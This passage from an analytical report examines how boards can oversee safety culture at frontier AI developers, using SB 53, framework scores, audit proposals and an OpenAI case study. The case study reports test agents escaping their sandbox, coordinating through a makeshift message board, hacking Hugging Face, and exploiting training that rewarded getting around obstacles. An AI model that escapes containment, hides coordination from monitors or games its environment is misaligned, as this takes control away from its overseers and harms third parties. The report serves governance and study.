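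The rules of proof favour the employee. FindLaw's text shows that an employee who sues has to prove only that the report probably contributed to the retaliation, for example a lost promotion. The company then has to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have made the same decision anyway. A judge deciding whether to grant a temporary order must also consider the chilling effect on other employees.

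### What directors receive

SB 53 requires the company to share "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors at least once each quarter. If an employee has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share them with that person, but it must still share them with the rest of the board.

Directors are entitled to learn what people reported and how the company responded, which is much more useful than a count of reports. They should insist on the full text, with identifying details removed, because the law does not specify a format and directors may learn little from summaries, as the case of Commonwealth Bank's audit committee shows.

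The exception is also weak because it excuses the company from telling the accused person but does not forbid it. If a tester accused the chief executive, the staff running the channel could still pass on the report, and many would feel obliged to. A board can fix this by requiring that such reports go straight to a named non-executive director and to nobody in management.

Officers may receive the reports before directors do, and the law does not require the board to discuss them without management present. It also does not specify what should happen in quarters with no reports, which will be common because it covers so few employees.

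It is also unclear who would notice if a company failed to share the reports. The law's civil penalty, which the legislature reduced from a maximum of $10 million to $1 million, covers failures such as not publishing a framework or not following it. The duty to inform directors is in a separate part of the law, the Labor Code, which relies on lawsuits for enforcement. An employee would have to sue over reports missing from board papers the employee had never seen. Directors are best placed to enforce the duty, by asking for the reports every quarter.

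From January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and governor a yearly summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. These summaries will give outsiders some figures but will not cover reports that stay inside companies, so boards will still lack an industry benchmark.

### What five developers promise their staff

SB 53 sets a minimum, and some developers had already promised more in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the research group SaferAI, compared the frameworks of 12 companies. It left out other documents, so a developer whose framework doesn't mention reporting may still have a good reporting channel described in a staff handbook.

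Among the frameworks of the five largest frontier developers, Anthropic's had the most detailed promises. Staff could anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the framework, about possible violations. Anthropic also promised to have a policy protecting them from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Reports about the officer's own conduct would go to one or more directors, but Anthropic did not promise that the board would see other reports. The study assessed a May 2025 version of the framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

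xAI's promise of protection from retaliation extends to employees who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. OpenAI's framework referred to a whistleblower policy but, according to the study, did not commit to non-retaliation. Google DeepMind and Meta scored zero for speak-up culture, which on the study's scale means that their frameworks did not address it at all.

The table gives the scores for culture and, in the last column, for how clearly each framework explains what management and the board learn about risk.

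| Developer | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Culture overall | Reporting risk to management and board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% | 75% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% | 25% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 25% |

A promise to protect employees who report concerns is not enough, as the last two columns show. xAI's framework scored well on speaking up but did not explain how information about risk reaches the board. OpenAI's scored well on reporting test results and safeguards upwards, and highest of the five for having a board committee that oversees risk. But it scored poorly on protecting employees who disagree with the test results. The events at OpenAI between 2023 and 2026 show why a board needs both protection for employees who speak up and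 a way for information about risk to reach it.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to provide a channel for reporting safety concerns and to tell covered employees about their rights. A low score in the table should therefore no longer mean that safety testers have no channel. Developers can still promise more in their frameworks than the law requires, for example by letting all staff and contractors use the channel and by sending every serious report directly to a board committee.

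### What the scores measure

SaferAI's researchers graded each framework against 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas. Culture makes up 10% of one area, governance, and so only 2.5% of the total. Its three criteria, tone, risk culture and speak-up culture, have equal weight. A framework scores well on tone if its language shows a strong commitment to managing risk. It scores well on risk culture if it commits to building one or includes elements such as training and safety drills. It scores well on speak-up culture if it sets out clear whistleblowing procedures and commits to supporting people who report violations.

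With these weights, raising Google DeepMind's speak-up culture score from 0% to 100% would add less than one percentage point to its total score. A director should therefore look at the separate scores instead of the company's overall rank.

Some of the scores also rest on fairly thin evidence. xAI got half marks for tone partly because its framework says the company "seriously considers safety and security". It also got half marks for risk culture, based on a possible survey of employees' views on future developments in AI, which would reveal little about whether they feel able to object to a release. Anthropic got half marks for risk culture for mandatory training in information security. NVIDIA scored highest for risk culture, with 75%, for building risk management into engineers' daily work, interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs and running regular safety drills. Those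 practices are closer to what nuclear assessors look for, if NVIDIA carries them out.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether companies do what they promise. They cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety documentation even though it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. They also say that scoring involves judgement, and disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that tied with Anthropic for the highest speak-up score. Two other researchers reviewed each set of scores, which makes careless errors less likely.

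The study also found that seven of the 12 frameworks, including OpenAI's and Meta's, did not mention internal audit of AI risks, although internal auditors produced some of the best culture evidence in the UK reports. None of the 12 companies committed to letting outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, so a board should put that commitment in the contract before a culture review starts.

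### Audits that would look inside

Neither this study nor *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for outside audits of AI developers, measured the culture inside a company. The proposal describes outside assessment of safety culture as "comparatively rare", which suggests that some has taken place. Companies may also survey their own staff without publishing the results, and the EU Code gives signatories a reason to run such surveys.

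The proposal has four levels of audit, and each higher level provides more access and more confidence in the findings. The dates are the proposal's January 2026 estimates.

| Level | Duration | Evidence about how the company behaves | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Company documents and interviews with key staff | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
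| 2: moderate | At least several months | Interviews across departments, release checklists and records of decisions | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years | Safety-culture assessment, access to all relevant staff and to internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

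The proposal recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It lists a safety-culture assessment only at the third level, alongside full access to the company's models and continuous monitoring of its computing. Outsiders who suspect that a company is hiding something may need all three, but a culture assessment doesn't require the other two. Assessors can complete one at a nuclear plant in two weeks, without new technology.

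The second level already includes much of the useful work. Auditors interview staff to compare how decisions are made in practice with what company policy requires, and they check the answers against release checklists and records of concerns that staff escalated. Dutch supervisors trace a bank's decisions in a similar way. According to the proposal, interviews may also reveal a habit of cutting corners, which could help auditors find weaknesses in the technical safeguards.

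At the second level, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the parts they sample are typical. A board can make deception less likely by ordering managers to cooperate. It can reduce the risk of an unrepresentative sample by choosing the sample itself, for instance the last release that staff argued about. Managers could still coach interviewees, so the auditors should choose whom to interview.

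Under the proposal, boards and executives would both receive full, unredacted reports, and shorter versions would be published. For a culture review, the board should receive the report first, because executives may be among its subjects. The proposal also calls for limits on auditors moving to and from the companies they audit and, from the third level up, for someone other than the company to pay. A board that commissions its own review can't easily meet the payment condition, since the money comes from the company. But it can have a committee of non-executive directors choose the assessors, approve their fee and decide whether to hire them again.

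## OpenAI, 2023 to 2026: what outsiders learned and what the board could have known

OpenAI has left more public evidence about its culture than any other frontier developer. A former director has described what the board did not hear, employees have published essays when they resigned, journalists have obtained internal documents, and in August 2026 the company published its own investigation of a serious safety incident. This evidence doesn't show that OpenAI has the worst culture in the industry, because staff elsewhere may have had as much to complain about and kept quiet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and Meta's models have also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

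Most of the evidence has more than one possible explanation. An event may reflect the company's priorities, a technical failure that any developer could have had, or a dispute between people who no longer trusted each other.

### What the 2023 board did not hear

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days.

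Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman, explained the decision on a podcast in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had more than once given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked.

According to *The Optimist*, journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, Altman told directors in late 2022 that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. The book also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India at about the same time without the joint board's approval. OpenAI's directors found out only because an employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a board meeting.

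The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board and read more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings. WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal.

The two accounts are less contradictory than they look, since directors can stop trusting a chief executive over what they hear about safety without thinking any product is dangerous. The dismissal was largely a dispute between people. The missing approvals are better evidence about safety culture, because somebody skipped a safety step and nobody told the board.

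Toner's request for proof is the most useful part of the story for other directors. It required no knowledge of language models. The hallway conversation happened by luck, but a board could make requests like Toner's routine by asking to see the signed safety approval before every release.

### Leike's complaint and the missing computing power

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture and processes at the company had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024).

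On its own, this is one person's opinion, and Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. But in the same series of posts, he also wrote that the team had struggled to get enough computing power, a claim that a director could check. In July 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Any director could have asked each quarter how much the team had requested and how much it had received.

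A shortage might have had an innocent cause, because ChatGPT was growing fast and chips were scarce. Altman publicly agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

### The exit agreements

The same week, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from saying it existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose his equity.

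Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity, that the clause should never have been in the documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then reported that he had signed the 2023 corporate papers that gave the company the power to take back equity. His signature doesn't prove that he read every clause, but it makes his denial less convincing. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

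This document is the most informative evidence from 2024 about culture. It doesn't depend on anyone's impressions, no technical difficulty explains it, and it applied to everyone who left, whatever their relations with Altman. It also makes other evidence less reliable, because a director can't be reassured by hearing few complaints from former employees if they have to stay silent to keep their savings.

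It would also have been easy to discover. A director could have asked the legal department for the standard exit agreement and read it in half an hour. The UK regulator's 2018 guidance for boards had already listed non-disclosure agreements as something to look at.

### A memo that did reach the directors

At least once, OpenAI's board learned of a security problem before the public did. Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where staff discussed OpenAI's technology, and the company told employees and the board that April but did not tell the public, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*.

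Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the superalignment team, thought OpenAI's security was poor and wrote an internal memo about it. By his account, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #8*, he shared the memo with the board after a major security incident, and the company reprimanded him for doing so. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking information, which he considers a pretext. Mowshowitz warned that this was only one side of the story. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his dismissal.

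Outsiders can't tell whether Aschenbrenner's dismissal was fair, and it may have been partly personal. But if he was reprimanded over the memo, management was discouraging staff from warning directors, which would be bad even if the memo was wrong about security. A director who received the memo could have checked by calling him three months later and asking whether anyone had objected to it.

### A committee with power over releases

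OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, eleven days after Leike's posts, with Altman among its first members. That September the company made it an independent board committee without Altman. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

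Company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and the committee can delay a release until it is satisfied. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that the committee would keep its power to halt a release and remain under the nonprofit's board.

On paper this is a much stronger arrangement than the one Toner described. But the committee can act only on what it knows about. Launches give it a regular occasion to hear about a model, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model mainly responsible for the July 2026 incident.

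### The warnings before July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also broke into OpenAI's own research computers. The main sources on the warning signs are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the company's investigation, and Axios' account of the full technical report.

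The earliest warning came from employees. According to a New York Times report based on emails the newspaper had seen, two employees told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. Marcus (2026) quotes the opening of the report in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

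| Date in 2026 | Warning | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees objected to weak monitoring during tests | Top executives | Pressed on to meet the release date |
| Late May | An agent used an improvised message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents using the message board to move through the network | On-call staff | Decided not to stop the evaluation |
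| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded a shared software service until it failed | The security team and the leaders of its response | Rebuilt the service, after which testing resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI, as a customer | Asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led investigators to the agents | The security team | Began stopping the test runs and told Hugging Face |

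The on-call staff of 27 June are the only people publicly known to have considered stopping the evaluation before the attack. People on call usually have little authority and only minutes to decide. They may have judged the alert sensibly given what they knew, since a different team had noticed the message board a month earlier.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet. That is true only of some employees. By OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled the 5 July outage were unaware of the message board and didn't understand how much the agents were communicating. At Commonwealth Bank, warnings about money laundering had likewise stayed with one committee.

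OpenAI's security team fixed what had failed without understanding the wider problem, like the staff who kept changing filters at Davis-Besse. The fix accidentally wiped the message board, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

### Technical failing or culture?

Part of the explanation is technical. The agents exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. A company with an excellent safety culture could have had both problems.

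The lack of monitoring is harder to excuse. OpenAI already had a system that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The two employees had complained about a similar gap.

If the Times described the emails accurately, the executives' answer is the clearest public evidence that OpenAI put a deadline ahead of safety. It still calls for some caution, because the employees were anonymous and a large company receives many warnings that come to nothing. Marcus concluded from the report that management should be replaced and that the board should be liable if it did nothing. A board would first want to read the whole exchange and find out how executives had answered other warnings that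 year.

The company was also inconsistent about how much blame it accepted. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote "should have" in the summary published the same day. A director might ask management which wording it stands by.

### Did the warnings reach the board?

No public evidence shows that any of these warnings reached a director before the attack. The earliest public reference to directors' involvement came on 24 July, when OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing its review. The company's August summary does not mention the board. Directors may have known more than the public record shows.

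Ordinary board reporting would probably have been too slow. Agents first reached the internet on 26 May and rebuilt the message board 43 days later, on 8 July. A committee that meets quarterly might not have met in between. California's quarterly reports to directors would have helped only if the two employees had used the formal channel instead of emailing executives.

A better safeguard would have been to require the company to tell the committee's chair within a day whenever a model escaped its restrictions, however minor the escape seemed. The chair could have asked who else had seen something similar and who had authority to stop the test without understanding the exploit. Directors could also have asked for a list of the tests that ran without monitoring and who had approved each exception.

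The outside investigation did not establish who should have acted in May and June. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour only from 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR praised the access it received, and the two organisations explained in a 91-page report what the agents were trying to do. But the decisions of most interest to a board came earlier, so the committee should commission its own assessment of them, with access to the emails and interviews with the people on call.

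OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond to an alert and who can stop or restart a test. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is an improvement because staff now have to justify continuing rather than stopping. Directors can also track this easily by asking how many severe alerts there were each quarter, how many led to a pause, and who overruled the rest.

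### The preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause catastrophic harm and designed safeguards. On 17 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and added the company's denial a day later. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

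Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks such as biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. OpenAI had also changed the team's leader in 2024 and 2025.

A reorganisation is weak evidence about culture. Putting specialists in the teams that build the models might give them more influence or make them dependent on managers who want to launch. The change came only weeks after the attack, which looks bad, but companies often reorganise after something goes wrong. Constantin worried that no single team would now see all the risks together, but OpenAI replied that one executive does.

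Directors should not have had to learn about this from a newspaper. The Safety and Security Committee could require notice before management moves or splits any team that judges whether a model is safe. It could then ask who will write the overall assessment for the next release and whether that person can refuse to sign.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI has confirmed that it dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dismissals became public on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang managed safety programmes.

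OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that each of the three gave a different reason for their dismissal. Korbak recalled being told, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and objected that "talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI has not linked the dismissals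 to METR or to the incident.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They said Wang had been given access to the recruiting inbox, had asked for that access to be removed, and had reported opening a sensitive email within minutes. They also said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

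Nobody outside the company can yet judge whether the dismissals were fair. The three may have broken reasonable rules, or managers may have used the rules against people they found inconvenient. Both could be true if staff had long broken a rule without consequences and the company enforced it only against these three.

Directors could check several of the disputed claims without any technical knowledge. OpenAI called its policies clear, while the letter described them as "being developed in real time" during the investigation. The committee can ask for the policies that applied and their dates. Balesni reportedly talked to members of OpenAI's board about work with other AI companies, so those directors can compare the letter with what they remember. Directors should also know whether there is a "board-level memo", since the letter mentions rumours that one was shared, which the company never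 raised with the letter's writers.

The dismissals may have made colleagues afraid, which would matter even if every dismissal was justified. An employee who doesn't know which rule the three broke may decide it is safest never to talk to an outside evaluator. The former employees can't establish from outside whether their colleagues are afraid, and they have an interest in believing that they are. The board could hire an outside firm to interview the remaining safety staff within a few weeks, and could check whether METR and other evaluators were hearing less from those staff than before.

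Directors would have done better to act earlier. A board can require an independent director to read the file before management dismisses anyone who tests models for danger or serves as a contact for outside investigators. The director need not have a veto, because managers who know that someone outside their chain of command will read their reasons are more likely to write them down and apply the rules evenly.

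Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI developers alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That slightly overstates OpenAI's control in this case. OpenAI decided which week METR could study, but Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's models paused until independent oversight existed.

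### Robinson's essay

On 3 October 2026, two days after the news of the dismissals, The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) summarised the essay and OpenAI's reply.

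Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. Robinson argued that advanced AI needs safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation, and that a company sprinting "from one launch to the next" was not taking enough care. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

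Some evidence supports the reply. After the July incident, OpenAI paused part of its training, kept its largest planned run on hold, delayed the release of its Astra model and reported significant costs. But these decisions followed an accident, so they don't contradict Robinson's complaint that the company learns by trial and error.

This is evidence about culture more than about any technical failing. OpenAI's stated policy of iterative deployment seems to rest on what Schein would call a basic assumption, that the next mistake will be small enough to learn from. That assumption was reasonable when a mistake meant an embarrassing answer from a chatbot.

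Robinson is also a better witness than most people who leave, because the job covered 12 launches rather than one dispute. At any time in those years, a director could have asked Robinson how many launch dates had changed because of something in a safety report. The company's records should also contain the answer. If no dates had changed, the board could have asked why without waiting for an essay, though the models might simply have passed their tests.

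### What resignations can and cannot tell a board

People have resigned from other developers too. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned in a two-page public letter that "the world is in peril". According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026), at least four prominent people left Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI that week, and their reasons varied.

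Sharma wrote in his letter that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself and in society as well as at Anthropic. He did not accuse the company of a particular safety failure. A reader could take the letter as a warning about Anthropic's culture or as one person's decision to live differently. Anthropic's board would learn little from it unless someone asked Sharma which decisions had prompted it.

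Leike's departure was more informative because he made a claim about computing power that others could check. Even so, a single resignation is weak evidence about safety culture, because researchers at AI developers receive generous offers from competitors and can often afford to stop working. Those who write public essays are probably unhappier than those who leave quietly, and those who stay may be content, frightened or waiting for their shares to rise in value. OpenAI's exit agreements made departures even harder to interpret by discouraging former employees from criticizing the company.

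A cluster of departures is better evidence. Fortune reported that by August 2024 around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. Suppose a safety team of 30 normally loses 15% of its members a year, which is four or five people. If members decide independently whether to leave, the team would lose eight or more in about 7% of years, so a director shouldn't read much into one such year, but the team would almost never lose 15, which is half its members.

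But outsiders can tell from a number that large only that something happened to the team, not what it was. OpenAI had dissolved the superalignment team that May, and people whose team disappears often leave, whatever they think of the company's values. Fortune (2024) noted that Kokotajlo couldn't speak for all the others, but he suspected they shared his view that OpenAI wasn't ready for the systems it was close to building.

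A board has access to better evidence than farewell letters. It can compare turnover on the safety teams with turnover on product teams, and have someone outside the company interview everyone who leaves, with a written promise that nothing they say will affect their equity. If three people who barely know each other describe the same postponed safeguard, the directors have something to investigate. They also need to interview some of those who stayed, because leavers alone will give them too negative a view.

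### Christiano's test

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led a team at OpenAI, announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and called these figures subjective. He thought neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptably low.

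Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the other committee members took the risks seriously. He wanted the rest of the world to judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

This rule is sensible for outsiders, who have repeatedly had to choose between a former employee's word and a spokesperson's. It gives little weight to a promise to protect dissent and more to a published incident report. According to Korbak and colleagues, Altman publicly promised in September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators can say whether they get it, so anyone can judge whether OpenAI has kept that promise without having to interpret its culture.

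Directors would miss too much if they relied only on the evidence available to outsiders. In June 2026 an outsider could verify almost nothing about OpenAI's internal tests, while a committee member could have asked for the 27 June alert and the name of the person who let the evaluation continue. Christiano can now ask for such records and has the technical background to understand them, but the committee's other members could have asked for them before he arrived.

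## Can directors judge culture without judging the technology? A worked year at an AI developer

Any director can ask who let a test continue, but it may take technical knowledge to tell whether that person was wrong. Part-time directors can't check an AI developer's technical work, so judging its culture instead works only if they can learn enough from people's conduct alone. Directors and governance scholars disagree about whether they can, though most of their arguments are about companies in general.

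### What a layperson can see

The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD, 2017), which represents directors in the United States, called directors' independence "an advantage, not a hindrance" in overseeing culture. Chief Executive's *NACD Calls on Boards to Actively Monitor Corporate Culture* explains the idea with the observation that fish are unlikely to have discovered water. Directors are partly outside the culture that employees work in all day, so they may notice things employees miss.

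*The use and abuse of culture* (Hopkins, 2018) gives a stronger reason. Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, prefers to define culture by a group's collective practices because they are easier to observe than its values. To find out whether a rule is part of the culture, Hopkins looks at what happens when somebody breaks it. When Hopkins walked downstairs at one company's headquarters with a bag in each hand, a manager offered to carry one so that Hopkins could hold the handrail. At Hopkins's university, cyclists all ignore the signs to dismount, and nothing happens. A director can apply the same test to a safety framework by finding the last time someone departed from it and asking how colleagues reacted.

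A company's practices also show what it is organised to achieve. Investigators partly blamed a train crash at Glenbrook in Australia on a culture of punctuality, because the driver had been speeding to make up time. Hopkins found that the railway employed many people to keep trains on time. Top managers received punctuality figures twice a day, and supervisors interrogated drivers who arrived late. A director of an AI developer could compare how many people track the launch date with how many track unresolved safety findings, and how often executives hear from each group.

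Judges draw similar conclusions without being experts in the business. *Accountability for Flawed Corporate Culture* (Hill and Shapira, 2026) describes a shareholder lawsuit over Walmart's sales of opioids. The company had a compliance programme to detect suspicious sales. But the Delaware court noted that pharmacists earned bonuses for attracting opioid customers, that the company had underfunded monitoring, and that the programme was much better at catching theft from Walmart than suspicious opioid sales.

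The Walmart ruling came at an early stage, when the court has to draw reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour, and the company later settled for $123 million. Hill and Shapira also warn that judges' assessments of culture are likely to be "more art than science", but they still want boards to oversee culture more actively. Maizel (2025) argues in *Illegal Corporate Cultures* that US corporate law should require this oversight.

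### Where conduct stops being enough

One objection is that directors don't see the conduct either, because they "eat what they are fed" by management, as Hill and Shapira put it. According to *Many Directors Are Culture Clueless*, only half of directors told NACD that they understood the behaviour and values of front-line staff.

Tapestry Networks' *Activating Culture and Ethics from the Boardroom* (2021) draws on interviews with about 40 directors, who held almost 80 board seats between them. One had sat on a board of 12 that replaced its chief executive after an ethical crisis. The directors discovered only then that the chief executive and the senior team had disliked each other immensely. A board that can overlook hostility among executives it meets regularly can easily miss a frightened tester three levels down.

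A board can improve its access by meeting more people and hiring others to look. It is harder to answer the objection that nobody can tell whether managers were right to overrule a concern without judging the concern itself. For example, *Unsafe at any AUC* recounts that the risk department at Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, ran a stress test that revealed how vulnerable the bank's bonds were to rising interest rates. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers rushed to withdraw their money.

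A director who asked only whether the finding was closed would have been reassured. Asking what had changed would have revealed that it was the model's assumptions, which is a good reason to be suspicious. But models sometimes need correcting, and judging whether the new assumptions were reasonable takes financial knowledge. Similarly, if a new AI model fails a safety test and then passes after the testers change the scoring, the change may have improved the test or made it worse.

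The table shows what can happen when managers overrule a tester who thinks a model is more dangerous than its score suggests.

| | The tester was right | The tester was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Managers listened, gave reasons and kept a record | An honest but possibly dangerous mistake | Everything worked |
| Managers rushed, gave no reason or punished the tester | Bad conduct and a dangerous model | Bad conduct that did no harm this time |

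A layperson can tell the rows apart but not the columns, so a lay director would approve of everything in the top row, including the dangerous mistake. An expert who looked only at the science could make the opposite error and excuse the bad conduct in the bottom right. Directors who can't assess the concern may also side with whoever is more upset or more fluent, which would be unfair to managers whose tester objects to everything.

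Few directors can judge the columns for themselves. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* cites a 2026 Conference Board finding that only 23% of directors describe themselves as fluent in AI. The share is probably higher at frontier developers, but a director can be fluent in AI and still be unable to tell whether a test of biological knowledge is any good.

After investigating the Texas City explosion, the CSB called for BP to appoint a director with relevant technical experience. The CSB's *Best Practice Guidance for Corporate Boards of Directors and Executives*, written for offshore oil and gas companies after the Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, gives the same advice and also recommends periodic formal assessments of culture. The guidance is voluntary and offers no evidence that boards that follow it have fewer accidents, but a board that followed it would at least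 not treat a culture review as a substitute for technical knowledge.

### Deciding in advance which concerns count

If the board does find a bad culture, it can order training, a hotline and an official critic for every launch, but none of these has a predictable effect on risk. In experiments on teams, for example, appointing a devil's advocate made little difference when the other members knew the role was a formality. *Unsafe at any AUC*, a July 2026 paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, warns against treating safety culture as a tool. It cites the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers think of culture as something like an operating system they can install.

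Hopkins is more optimistic and thinks culture starts to change as soon as top managers change what they measure, reward and punish. Shell told a Korean shipyard that if anyone died, the senior manager of that area would be dismissed immediately. According to Hopkins, safety behaviour changed at once after the first dismissal. This is an anecdote without figures, and the same rule could backfire at an AI developer, where a manager can hide a near miss more easily than a shipyard can hide a death. Hopkins's evidence suggests that boards can change what people do, but they still have to check whether a change made anyone safer.

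*Unsafe at any AUC* also points out that being allowed to raise a concern doesn't mean it will have any influence. Engineers repeatedly warned about launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold, and NASA launched it anyway. The paper argues that it matters whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a particular kind of concern as decisive, so that nobody has to win the argument each time.

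Technology companies already do this for reliability. Engineers who keep online services running agree with management on how much failure is acceptable. If a service exceeds that limit, the engineers can delay new features. Leaders can usually override the limit, but they have to accept a review afterwards.

An AI developer's board could adopt a similar rule for safety. For instance, an unresolved objection from two senior testers might delay a launch by ten days, unless the chief executive overrode it in writing and accepted an outside review. Experts would have to help write the rule, since ten days may be too short to repeat a test. After that, a lay director could count the objections, delays and overrides, and so judge part of the safety question by people's conduct instead of the technology. But the rule does nothing if testers are afraid to object, so the board also needs to know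 how many of them are.

### What 72 answers reveal about 120 people

An invented AI developer has 3,000 staff, 120 of them in safety teams. An outside firm asks everyone whether they could delay a launch over a safety concern without harming their career. In the safety teams, 72 people answer and 45 of them say yes.
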